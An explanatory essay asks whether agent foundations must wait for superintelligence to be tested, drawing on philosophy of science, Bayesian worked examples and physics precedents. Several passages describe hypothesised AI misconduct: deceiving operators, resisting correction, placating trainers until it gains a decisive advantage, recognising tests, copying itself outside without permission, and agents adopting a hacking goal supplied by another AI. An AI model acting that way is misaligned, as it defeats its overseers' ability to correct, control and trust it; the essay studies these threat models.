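# Does agent foundations have to wait for superintelligence to be tested?

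## What agent foundations claims and why its tests are put off

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how an ideal or very capable agent reasons, chooses and holds goals. An agent here is anything that acts to achieve goals, such as a person or perhaps an AI system. Researchers hope that a sound theory of agents will help engineers make advanced AI safe.

Many of the best-known claims in agent foundations concern superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one. When critics observe that present AI models do not behave as the theory led them to expect, defenders often answer that the theory concerns superintelligence and that present models do not test it. This report calls that answer the deferral reply. It can be reasonable, because scientists in other fields have waited decades for the means to test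 a theory, but one form of it would excuse the theory from any evidence at all.

Most of the early work on agent foundations came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, by MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky had realised that giving such an AI human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned to that problem. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on foundational mathematics, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy called "highly theoretical". Today MIRI mostly warns the public and campaigns for a halt to AI development. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino,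 2026) reports that Soares, MIRI's president, thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left.

MIRI published its research agenda in December 2014. It renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda the institute was starting, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

### Coherent agents and what they would seek

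The central idealisation in agent foundations, an agent that maximises expected utility, comes from economics. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over outcomes. Suppose a farmer can cut her hay today, for a crop she values at 60, or let it grow for another week. She will value the crop at 100 if the week stays dry and at 20 if it rains, and the forecast gives a 70 per cent chance of a dry week. The expected utility of waiting is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, against 60 for cutting now, so an agent that maximises expected utility waits. With the same values, it would cut whenever the chance of a dry week fell below 50 per cent.

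A coherent agent chooses as if it were pursuing one consistent set of goals. Formally, its choices maximise expected utility. Suppose the farmer cuts her hay when the chance of a dry week is 40 per cent but waits when it is 70 per cent. If her values are fixed, these choices are coherent only if she values rained-on hay at least as much as dry hay. The definition concerns only the pattern of choices and leaves open whether the agent actually calculates expected utility.

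*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes this picture of an agent alongside a different tradition that treats an agent as an active predictor, and it leaves the definition open. According to the paper, a mathematical answer would need to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, or to find that it has none.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. An AI with the goal of proving theorems and an AI with the goal of making steel would both do better with more electricity and computers, and worse if somebody switched them off. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, take this claim from Steve Omohundro and conclude that a superintelligent agent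 would by default have reasons to take resources that people now use, to deceive its operators and to resist attempts to change it. It would have these reasons even without a desire for power, as long as it had a goal and could plan for it competently.

The argument assumes that an AI plans towards its goals with some consistency. It has to do so before it will pursue resources, even if they would help with nearly any goal. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes this premise a separate claim, that superintelligence is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour. Much of the dispute over evidence is about this premise, since it seems that studying present models might tell us something about it.

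Soares and Fallenstein also explain why they want the theory worked out before a superintelligence is built. They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002) that used a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds designs by variation and selection) to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The device passed the test in a way nobody had modelled. Soares and Fallenstein argue that such a surprise from a superintelligence could be catastrophic, so good test results are not enough, and engineers need a formal understanding of why the system will keep working outside the test.

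They divide that understanding into two parts: a precise statement of the problem the system is to solve, and an account of why this particular system solves it. Only the statement of the problem is open to research now. Their model is Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described ideal chess play as a search through the tree of possible moves. No machine can search the full tree, but the description specifies what a practical chess program is approximating. The agenda's open problems are of the same kind: how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should weigh mathematical statements it has not yet proved, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than it is. The account of why a real system works, they write, must wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist, so the programme postponed that part of its work from the beginning.

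### Altair's statement of the reply

*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) gives the plainest statement of the reply that tests come later. It is a post on LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. Alex Altair works in the field, and people ask him which experiments he plans. To him the question sounds like a request for a soldered prototype. He spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing and trying to prove theorems, and he has never thought he needed an experiment next.

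His reasons come quickly, one after another. Powerful agents do not exist, so he cannot study them. Building one to find out would be a bad trade, because he expects such agents to be fatally dangerous by default. Existing models are no substitute, because they do not display the phenomenon that he wants to understand. (He grants, in a footnote to *Agent foundations*, that other branches of AI safety can usefully experiment on existing models, since they ask different questions.)

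He also makes the stronger claim that he already has enough information about agents, from decades of ordinary life and intensive discussion with other researchers, but does not yet understand it. He says chemists need a great deal of data because everyday observation cannot rule out enough theories of matter, and he does not believe this is true of agents. He expects the answers to follow from what people already know, as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. He cites cosmology, nuclear physics and the theory of computation as precedents.

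If that last claim is right, the earlier reasons hardly matter, because nobody would need to examine a powerful agent, whether or not one exists and however dangerous it is. The deferral reply is several different replies, and people who give it tend to switch between them.

### Four versions of the deferral reply

One version of the argument for waiting is that powerful agents don't exist yet, so the theory should become testable when they do. Altair's remark about danger complicates this, because if the first powerful agent is likely to kill the people who built it, they probably won't be able to use the results. Physicists also had to wait to test for the Higgs boson, but without that danger. Measuring whether more capable existing models behave more coherently can still provide weak evidence about models nobody has built.

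A second version is that present models are a different kind of system, so the tests have to wait for a change in how AI systems work, not just for more of the same. Thane Ruthenis has argued this about language models, the AIs trained to predict text and then tuned to be useful, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Superhuman Go and chess programs are another test case, because they far surpass every human at their games yet never became agents in the wider world. Anyone who holds this version should say in advance what feature is missing. Someone who dismisses the good behaviour of current models because they are the wrong kind of system also cannot count in the theory's favour an incident like the one in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Math for AI safety* notes that another AI agent, not a human,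 had supplied that goal.

A third version grants that present models may be the relevant kind of thing but holds that their good behaviour fits both the theory and its rival. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggested that an AI punished in training for trying to seize control of its reward would learn to placate its trainers until it had a decisive advantage. If so, a capable AI with bad goals would behave well in training, just as one with good goals would, and good behaviour alone could not distinguish them. This version is at issue in disputes over what language models' grasp of human values implies for older predictions, and over the sharp left turn, Soares's predicted moment when an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. It is also the target when Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu charge that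 the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is unfalsifiable.

The remaining argument is that agent foundations is closer to mathematics and needs no experiment. A theorem about coherent agents is indeed true or false regardless of what any model does. But whether any real AI meets the theorem's assumptions is an empirical question, and the warnings about extinction depend on the answer. Yudkowsky ran into this difficulty in 2021, when he had to say what utility theory predicts. MIRI's changes of research plan between 2014 and 2024 are a more practical test of the argument, because they show how far its researchers got with mathematics alone.

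### The objection from partial agents

The highest-rated comment under Altair's post is by an anonymous writer who does not work on AI safety. Its best complaint concerns systems that are only partly agents. There may be no superintelligence to study, but researchers can study humans, who are generally intelligent and pursue goals some of the time. They can also study AI models, which are somewhat intelligent and somewhat agentic, and experiments on them are cheap to run and repeat. Researchers can check whatever a theory of agency implies about these systems, and if it implies nothing about them, it is unclear why anyone should trust it about the first powerful AI.

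The commenter uses the field's own forecast to answer the objection that powerful AI will be different. Soares expects the first minds that humanity makes to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no cleanly separated goal that the rest of the system serves. If he is right, the first powerful AI will fall outside the theory for the same reason that humans and present models do. A defender can answer that such a mind may become more orderly as it reflects, and that the theory describes what it turns into. Soares's passage leaves room for that. But the people who build the first powerful AI have to deal with it before then, and that is when the commenter wants the theory to be useful.

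Another commenter, aysja, objected to the claim that work without experiments almost always fails. Aysja argued that many basic concepts came from thought before experiment, such as Einstein's treatment of simultaneity, Galileo's instantaneous velocity, Szilard's answer to the puzzle of Maxwell's demon, and Turing's machines. The anonymous writer had complained that people remember only the elegant mathematics that turned out useful. Aysja replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a low rate of success can be worth accepting if the successes are large enough. The anonymous writer answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists afterwards tested them, repaired them and threw some away.

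Both have a point, but about different stages of research. aysja's list shows that a researcher may begin with armchair reasoning, which is a good defence of how Altair spends his working day. It does not answer the objection from partial agents, which is about how anyone would find out that the resulting theory was wrong.

How much the precedents help also depends on what agency is like. Mateusz Bagiński, who was sympathetic to the post, pointed out that the theory of agents might resemble the theory of computation, where most of the progress came from a clean definition, or the study of complex systems, where people can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate the rest. He thought only time would tell. The anonymous commenter had quoted Richard Ngo's older scepticism about physics-like theories of intelligence at length, but Ngo replied in the thread that he had changed his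 mind and now held something close to the view he used to criticise. Two readers also questioned one of Altair's precedents. They doubted that Turing had worked out computability in order to build better computers, and one recalled that he was solving a problem in pure mathematics.

Altair conceded more in his reply than in the post. He explained that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and once he has a theory that makes strong claims he will look for concrete ways to apply it. "But I don't even have one yet," he wrote. He had been working on it for a little over three years and would not be surprised if it took a few more. When Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, which physicists cannot test at the energies it describes, Altair rejected the premise. He said he wants a theory of agency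 in general, not of idealised superintelligence, and one that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

In the post, he said the theory is about superintelligence, but here he says it is unfinished. This reply is easier to defend, but it justifies putting off tests only until the theory is finished, since it could then be tested on present models at once. It also fits poorly with his earlier remark that existing models do not display the phenomenon. Both can be true if a good theory of agency would also identify systems that are not agents, or are agents only in part. But then that remark is itself a prediction about existing models, and at present only his judgement supports it.

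Showell still wanted to see any predictions the field already had. Cole Wyeth, another reader, offered one based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every explanation a computer could run and gives simpler ones more weight. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at a task drawn from this ideal without extra training for it, and he reported that they apparently do. He took this as some evidence that the models approximate the ideal when they learn from the text in front of them, though he called the connection "very loose". The prediction does not test instrumental convergence, because it concerns how a system predicts and leaves open what goals it has. But Wyeth did use the theory to make a prediction about present models and then check it.

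## Telling a postponed test from a protected theory

Wyeth could check his prediction on language models that already existed. The central warnings of agent foundations have no such direct test yet, so it is hard to tell whether a defender who asks for patience is waiting for a test or avoiding one. Philosophers of science argued for decades about how to distinguish the two, mostly using examples from physics.

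### Four philosophers on waiting

In *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in Vienna in 1919. Adler at once explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. Popper concluded that behaviour is no evidence for a theory that could explain any behaviour. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would seem to shift outward during an eclipse, and the photographs taken in 1919 might have shown no shift. Popper wrote that supporters can always rescue a refuted theory by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it, but that doing so weakens its claim to be science. *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, gives rules for such changes. Scientists may change a definition, but they must then examine the theory as if it were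 new, and they may not quietly start using a word differently. They may add an assumption only if the theory then rules out more than it did before. By these rules, a researcher who raises the threshold for "superintelligence" each time a model behaves well has a new theory each time and must examine it afresh.

Imre Lakatos thought it a mistake to hold a young theory to strict refutation. He judged whole research programmes, meaning series of theories that share a core while scientists adjust the assumptions around it. In his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he wrote that a programme's first versions may apply only to ideal cases that do not exist, and that an interesting test may take decades to arrive. His main example is Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom. In 1913 the model could not explain some spectral lines that Alfred Fowler had produced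 in a tube of hydrogen and helium. Bohr answered that the lines came from helium and predicted that they would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine, which they did. Fowler objected that the wavelengths were still slightly off. Bohr then allowed for the small motion of the nucleus, which he had treated as fixed, and Fowler conceded. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its repairs lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if its repairs only restore the fit, as when Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m + 1) in a formula for molecular spectra because the data required it. He wanted to shelter a young programme "for a while", as long as it was progressive.

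In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Paul Feyerabend asked how long a research programme that seems to be degenerating should be given to recover. Without a time limit, Lakatos's standard never requires anyone to abandon it, because it may be about to recover. Any limit invites the objection, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" One of Lakatos's own historical examples shows why this is hard to answer. The kinetic theory of heat trailed its rival for decades before Einstein and Smoluchowski used it to explain Brownian motion in 1905, and it is hard to see what deadline a fair judge could have set in 1890. Feyerabend concluded that no permanent rule governs such decisions, and string theorists still face his question. But the question is mainly about when to give up on a theory. An outsider who only wants to know how far to believe a theory today can judge it by what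 it has predicted so far, without setting a deadline.

Larry Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory, which means working on it, from accepting it, which roughly means treating it as the best account available. *Rationally warranted promise*, a paper on which theories deserve further work, credits him as one of the first philosophers to see that pursuit has its own standards. According to von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, Laudan held that it is rational to pursue a research tradition whose theories are getting better at solving problems faster than those of any rival. Pursuit without acceptance is common. For most of the nineteenth century, according to Whitt (2023), in *Theory Pursuit*, many chemists used Dalton's atomic theory in their research without accepting it. A case for pursuit is enough to justify Altair's days of pacing and trying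 to prove theorems, but a public warning that superintelligence will probably kill everyone needs much more. Even acceptance in Laudan's sense would not justify that warning, because scientists often accept theories long before the evidence warrants believing them true, as Laudan (1981) observed in *The Philosophy of Progress*.

### How much one well-behaved model should count

Probability makes the question of belief more exact. Let hypothesis T be that superintelligence will be misaligned by default, which means that its goals will conflict with human interests unless engineers find a way to prevent it. Let R be the rival hypothesis that it will not. Someone who has no idea which is right gives each 50%. She now tests a present model, perhaps by giving it an easy opportunity to deceive its user. Even under T she expects a present model to behave well most of the time, so she puts the probability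 of good behaviour at 0.90 if T is true and 0.95 if R is true. (These figures are invented for illustration. Much of the real dispute is about what they should be.)

Bayes' rule gives her new probability for T after either result:

- after good behaviour, (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 48.6%
- after bad behaviour, (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 66.7%

The size of each change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, for good behaviour and 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 for bad behaviour. A ratio of 1 would produce no change.

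Bad behaviour raises her confidence in T by almost 17 points and good behaviour lowers it by about 1.4. This doesn't bias the test towards T, because she expects good behaviour far more often. Averaged over both hypotheses, the probability of good behaviour is 0.925 and that of bad behaviour is 0.075. Her expected confidence after the test is therefore 0.925 × 48.6% + 0.075 × 66.7%, which is 50% apart from rounding, the same as before the test. The expected change has to be zero, because if she could foresee that the test would on average make her more confident in T, she should be more confident already.

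Small changes also add up. After thirty independent good results, she multiplies the odds on T by 0.90 / 0.95 thirty times, and T falls to about 16.5%. About thirteen good results cancel one bad one. So a defender of T can fairly say that one polite chatbot shows very little, but that doesn't mean a long record of good behaviour shows very little too.

That calculation assumes that the thirty results are independent. They may instead come from one model, or from several models that companies trained in much the same way on much the same text. The model may recognise tests, or it may be placating its trainers, as in Soares and Fallenstein's scenario, in which case it would pass the thirtieth test for the same reason it passed the first. If the thirty results amount to one result, T stays at 48.6%.

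The truth is probably somewhere in between, as in this modified example. Suppose that if T is true, training has an 80% chance of producing a model that passes every test of this kind and a 20% chance of producing one that passes half of them. If R is true, the chances are 90% and 10%. The probability of passing a single test is still 0.90 under T and 0.95 under R. But after a handful of passes she can be nearly sure that her model always passes, and her probability for T settles at about 47%. Another thousand passes would not lower it further, so to learn more about T she would need a different kind of test or a model trained differently.

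Bad results can depend on one another in the same way. If a hundred copies of one model take part in the same misdeed, that is closer to one bad result than to a hundred.

### When good behaviour can count for almost nothing

Someone who believes T can therefore legitimately give bad behaviour more weight than good, sometimes far more. Suppose the probability that a model copies itself to an outside computer without permission in a given test is 1 in 1,000 if T is true and 1 in 100,000 if R is true. One case would raise the probability of T from 50% to 99%, while one test without it would lower it only to 49.98%. But anyone who reasons this way is also committed to expecting the act very rarely, and to lowering the probability of T from 50% to about 27% after a thousand independent tests without it.

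If he gives good behaviour no weight, he cannot count bad behaviour in favour of T. Giving it no weight means that its probability is the same under T as under R. The model behaves either well or badly in any one test, so the two probabilities add up to 1 under each hypothesis, and the probability of bad behaviour must also be the same under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 whichever way the test turns out. Anyone who treats an alarming incident as a warning about superintelligence must accept that the absence of such incidents was at least slightly reassuring.

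The rule applies to each kind of test separately. A defender of T can consistently hold that a chatbot's good behavior tells us nothing about T and that the behavior of an AI working unsupervised for days tells us a lot, provided they also lower their confidence in T when an unsupervised AI behaves well. The rule also applies to people who believe R. An optimist who cites helpful chatbots as evidence but dismisses every incident as an early problem that will be fixed makes the same mistake in the other direction.

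### Whether unfalsifiability is symmetric

Critics and defenders of MIRI have argued online about which side should have to make a prediction. One critic said that someone nearly certain that an asteroid will hit the Earth should be able to say where in the sky to look for it. The critic complained that MIRI is nearly certain of catastrophe because of its understanding of intelligence, yet does not use that understanding to make unusual predictions about the years before the catastrophe.

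A defender preferred the example of a dog in a burning room. People who expect the dog to die also expect the fire to grow and the room to get hotter. They could easily be wrong about that, and if they are right, they have predicted better than everyone who said the fire would go out. Someone who agrees that the fire will grow but thinks the dog will somehow survive makes the same predictions until the end, so neither view can be tested against the other before then. The defender concluded that this kind of unfalsifiability cannot be a complaint against only one of the views. If their predictions agree so far, people have to compare the arguments, assumptions and simplicity of each view, as scientists do when the data fit two theories.

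This is correct for two rival theories, because if T and R assign equal probability to each observation so far, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence favors neither. The argument also limits the credit that the worried side can claim for its successes. The defender listed several, including the expectations that general AI would come within our lifetimes and that it would act as an agent rather than a mere tool. These successes are evidence against people who expected otherwise, but not against an R that shares those expectations.

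But a critic does not need a rival theory. Someone who doubts both T and R and stays at 50% has made no forecast to defend, so the symmetry does not apply to her. If the evidence does not yet distinguish T from R, anyone who is 99% sure of T either started out that sure or was convinced by argument alone, and the critic can reasonably ask whether the argument justifies that much confidence.

Another participant made a better case for the worried side with a weaker claim. He or she argued that, to favour stopping AI development, it is enough to think that there is at least a 5% chance that AI could kill us, or that we cannot tell. On this view, the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims to know more, whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 90% or below 5%. Whether 5% is enough depends on what we would lose by stopping, which is a separate dispute. But the deferral reply fits "this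 might kill us" much better than "this almost certainly will", because waiting for a test is a reason to be unsure.

### Four questions to ask of each case

One way to tell a postponed test from a protected theory is to check whether anyone stated the scope condition, meaning which systems the theory applies to, before the evidence came in. A scope condition added after an awkward result may still be true, but by Popper's rule the amended theory is a new one and needs its own support. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein described an AI that placates its trainers, years before well-behaved chatbots gave anyone a motive to invent the idea.

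For a test to be postponed rather than avoided, we need to be able to recognise the system that would test the theory. "Once AI is capable enough" doesn't identify one, and unless someone says in advance how capable is enough, people can dismiss any well-behaved model afterwards as falling just short. The criterion could be a list of things the system can do, or some other feature that outsiders could check for. It can't be misbehaviour itself, because if we count a model as a real agent only once it starts seizing resources, no real agent could ever be evidence against the claim that real agents seize resources.

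Would anything we could see before then count against the theory? Bohr's helium lines might have failed to appear, which would have counted against his. Many theories have no such test at the start, but Popper did not think this made them worthless. He thought that nearly all scientific theories grew out of myths, and that a myth may contain important anticipations of science. But he wrote that its believers cannot claim in the meantime that empirical evidence supports it.

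Do the theory's defenders also reject favourable evidence from present models? This is often the easiest of the four questions to check, because people's past statements are on record. One can compare what a writer said when a model behaved well with what they said a few months later, when another model did something alarming.

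## Physics theories that waited for their tests

Feyerabend asked how long to wait, and in some famous cases the wait ended in success. Physicists detected gravitational waves 99 years after predicting them and found the Higgs boson 48 years after predicting it. During each wait, other parts of the theory kept passing tests, and physicists knew what kind of machine could test the rest.

### Gravitational waves, 1916 to 2015

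In Einstein's general theory of relativity, gravity is a curvature of space and time. In 1916 he worked out that moving masses should send out ripples in that curvature. A ripple stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in the direction at right angles to it. Physicists measure its strength as strain, which is the change in a length divided by the length, and Einstein knew the strain would be tiny. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott et al., 2016) recounts that physicists also argued about whether the waves were real until a conference at Chapel Hill in 1957. So for forty years the experts disagreed about what the theory implied here, and agent foundations is in roughly the same position now.

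General relativity had other support in the meantime. It accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, that Newton's theory left unexplained, and the eclipse photographs of 1919 agreed with it. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a spinning star that sends out regular radio pulses, in orbit with another dense star. If such a pair gives off gravitational waves, it loses energy and the stars draw together. Einstein's equations imply that their orbital period, a little under eight hours, should shorten by about 76 millionths of a second each year. Taylor and Joel Weisberg measured the change, and it matched the prediction. This was good evidence for the waves some thirty years before anyone detected one directly.

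Detecting gravitational waves directly required an instrument sensitive enough to measure the expected strain. Joseph Weber built the first detectors in the 1960s out of heavy metal cylinders that a wave would set ringing. He announced detections, but other groups could not reproduce them. Later physicists preferred laser interferometers, which send light down two long arms at right angles and compare the arms' lengths. The first large ones, including LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy, ran together between 2002 and 2011 and found nothing. Their teams published upper limits on how strong the waves from a given kind of source could be without being detected.

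On 14 September 2015 an upgraded LIGO, three to five times more sensitive in its best range than before, recorded a wave at both its sites. The peak strain was 1.0 × 10⁻²¹, which means that the length of its 4-kilometre arms changed by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. The signal matched the wave that general relativity predicts for two black holes, about 36 and 29 times as heavy as the sun, spiralling together and merging. To estimate how often noise could produce such a match, Abbott et al. shifted one site's time stamps so that no real wave could line up, then counted the remaining coincidences. Noise would produce a match that good less than once in 203,000 years. A second search, which looked for any burst common to both sites without using Einstein's waveforms, gave a figure of less than once in 22,500 years.

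Physicists could use a detector's sensitivity to calculate which gravitational waves it should detect, so they knew that finding none would be significant only if the detector was sensitive enough. In agent foundations, nobody has worked out how capable an AI must be before its failure to seek resources counts against instrumental convergence.

### The Higgs boson, 1964 to 2012

In 1964 Peter Higgs and several other physicists, working separately, proposed that a field fills all of space and gives certain particles their mass. Higgs pointed out that the field should have a particle of its own, but the theory did not predict that particle's mass. Physicists later built the field into the Standard Model, their theory of all the known particles and forces except gravity. They could then calculate, for any mass they assumed, how often a collision would produce the particle and what it would decay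 into.

In 1983 experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W and Z particles, which owe their mass to the Higgs field. They weighed about 80 and 91 GeV, close to what theorists had calculated. (A proton weighs a little under 1 GeV.) A very heavy Higgs particle would have slightly shifted the results of later precision measurements of such particles, and by early 2012 these measurements favoured a Higgs mass below roughly 150 GeV. An earlier collider had ruled out anything under 114 GeV.

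Without the Higgs boson, or something in its place, the calculated probability that two W particles scatter off each other rises above 100% at energies around 1,000 GeV, which is impossible. Something new had to appear by around that energy, and CERN built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to reach it. In July 2012, teams at its two main experiments announced a new particle at about 125 GeV. Physicists knew before they switched the machine on that the Standard Model would be in serious trouble if they found nothing at all.

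Most physicists had been confident about the Higgs for decades. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) traces that confidence to the 1980s and describes it as confidence in a general principle. Physicists did not claim to know whether there was one Higgs field or several, or whether the particle was elementary. Defenders of agent foundations can fairly say that they too are sure of a principle and unsure of the details. But the physicists' principle, though vague, implied that evidence for it had to appear by a certain energy.

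### Supersymmetry and the rising masses

Supersymmetry, by contrast, has no such limit. It is the hypothesis that each kind of known particle has a partner that nobody has seen yet. Many theorists expected the LHC to find some of these partners because of an argument about the Higgs particle. In the Standard Model, quantum effects ought to push the Higgs mass up to an enormous value unless other quantities happen to cancel them almost exactly. Partner particles would cancel these effects without any coincidence, but only if the partners were not much heavier than about 1,000 GeV. This argument was about what would be natural, and supersymmetry itself allows the partners to be far heavier.

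The partner particles predicted by supersymmetry did not appear. By the early 2020s the LHC experiments had ruled out, on common assumptions, partners of the gluon lighter than about 2,000 GeV. Many theorists raised the masses they expected. A few had already dropped the argument from the Higgs mass in 2004, before the collider ran, and proposed versions in which most partners are out of reach. In *Defend the integrity of physics*, Ellis and Silk (2014) warned that if the partners remain undetected, supporters can always say that the masses are above the energies tested so far.

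A physicist can reasonably expect heavier supersymmetric partners after a failed search, as long as she also becomes much less confident in supersymmetry. Suppose that before the LHC ran she gave supersymmetry a probability of 50%, and thought that if it was true there was an 80% chance of partners light enough for the LHC to find. After the LHC finds none, her probability should fall to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%, all of it for heavy partners. Starting from the same 50%, a colleague who had given light partners only a 20% chance falls just to 44%, but he could never have justified telling the public that a discovery was near.

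The same reasoning applies when someone raises the capability level at which the theory predicts an AI will start to seek resources. If a model above the old level but below the new one behaves well, the theory becomes less probable, by an amount that depends on how strongly its defenders had expected misbehavior by that point.

### Dawid's three arguments

String theory is harder to test than supersymmetry. It describes particles as tiny vibrating strings in a space with more than three dimensions. The extra dimensions are curled up so tightly that, according to Ellis and Silk, no practicable collider could reveal them. Physicists usually expect direct evidence of strings to appear near the Planck scale, about 10¹⁹ GeV, which is around 10¹⁵ times the energy of an LHC collision. Many string theorists trust the theory anyway.

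The philosopher Richard Dawid has tried to say when such trust could be reasonable. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, gives three arguments, none of which uses anything the theory itself predicts:

- **No alternatives.** Scientists have searched hard and long for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one.
- **Past success.** Earlier theories in the field that met the same conditions tended to pass their tests once experimenters could carry them out. The Standard Model is the usual example.
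- **Unexpected explanation.** Scientists devised the theory for one problem and then found that it also solves others. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*, a critique from 2021, mentions the entropy of black holes as *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) describes Dawid's case.

Dawid admits that each argument is weak alone. Scientists may have found no alternative because they were not clever enough. A new theory may be too unlike the old successes to inherit their record. And two problems may be connected for a reason unrelated to the theory that solves both. He thinks the arguments are stronger together because all three support the hypothesis that very few possible theories fit what we already know. A run of past successes, for instance, would be odd if scientists were just not clever enough to find the alternatives.

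He also says that arguments of this kind have never settled whether a theory is right, in any field, and he doesn't expect them to. He gives them much weight only where there have been experimental successes elsewhere in the same field. He gives no such weight to elegance or gut feeling, because nobody can measure them and they involve no observation of the outside world.

### The theorem and how much it proves

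Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger proved a theorem about the first argument. Let T be the claim that a theory agrees with all past and future observations, and let F be the fact that scientists have looked for an alternative without finding one. F can bear on T only through the number of alternatives that actually exist, which nobody knows. Whether a search fails also depends on the difficulty of the problem, which in their model includes the cleverness of the scientists and the resources they have. The proof needs five assumptions:

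- If we already knew the number of alternatives, F would tell us nothing more about T.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make T more likely.
- At least two numbers of alternatives are possible, and the smaller makes both T and (at some difficulty) a failed search strictly more likely than the larger does.

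Then P(T | F) > P(T), so the failed search raises the probability of the theory. Write yᵢ for the probability that there are exactly i alternatives, dⱼ for the probability that the difficulty is j, tᵢ for the probability of T given i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ for the probability of F given both. Summing over all i, k and j,

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ).

Both brackets are at least zero when i is smaller than k and at most zero when i is larger, so no term in the sum is negative. The last assumption makes at least one term positive. The result holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as she isn't certain.

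How much a failed search for alternatives raises the probability of T depends on how hard the problem was already thought to be. In an invented example, there are either no alternatives or ten, with equal probability, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. T has a 90% chance if there are no alternatives and a 10% chance if there are ten. A search always fails if there are no alternatives. If there are ten, it fails 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. A failed search then raises the probability of T from 50% to about 63%, and raises the probability that the problem is hard by the same amount. Someone who was already 90% sure that the problem was hard should raise T only to about 54%.

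Dawid and colleagues themselves say that a failed search for rival theories may be better evidence that the problem is too complicated for current science than that the theory is true. This matters a lot for agent foundations, which Altair calls a harder type of research than ordinary science or mathematics. He wishes it had as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology. If a small group working on a very hard problem fails to find a rival theory, it has learned little about whether one exists.

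### The objections of 2014 and after

Ellis and Silk thought Dawid was changing the standard by letting theoretical discoveries, instead of observations, raise belief in a theory. They gave examples of beautiful ideas that turned out wrong, such as Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices, and they called string theory a promissory note. They argued that researchers may not have found the alternatives to it yet, or that there may be no need for one theory of all the forces. Ellis and Silk proposed asking the supporters of any theory what evidence would persuade them to abandon it. If there is none, they said, the theory isn't scientific.

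The physicist Carlo Rovelli has a stake in the matter because he works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory. He accepted that theorists may trust untested ideas, as Kepler trusted Copernicus before the data favoured him. But in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Rovelli (2016) objected to the word "confirmation". Philosophers who use probability say that evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability at all, while most people take a confirmed theory to be one they can rely on. He also observed that supporters of loop quantum gravity, given their own assumptions, call it the only game in town too. Any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, so an argument from the lack of alternatives is only as good as its assumptions.

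Rovelli then used probability to argue against string theory. He wrote that string theorists had wrongly predicted partner particles at low energies, black holes at CERN and a negative cosmological constant. The theory is flexible enough to survive these failures, he argued, but each one must lower its probability. He was astonished that Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, still put that probability at 98.5%. Rovelli's logic is sound, but his claim that the missing partner particles lower the probability "dramatically" seems too strong. String theory can accommodate heavy partners, so the size of the drop depends on how confidently it led people to expect light ones.

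Dawid replied that he had never meant conclusive confirmation and that readers who disliked the word could say "assessment". That answers the complaint about language, but string theorists still have to explain how they arrived at probability estimates as high as 98.5%.

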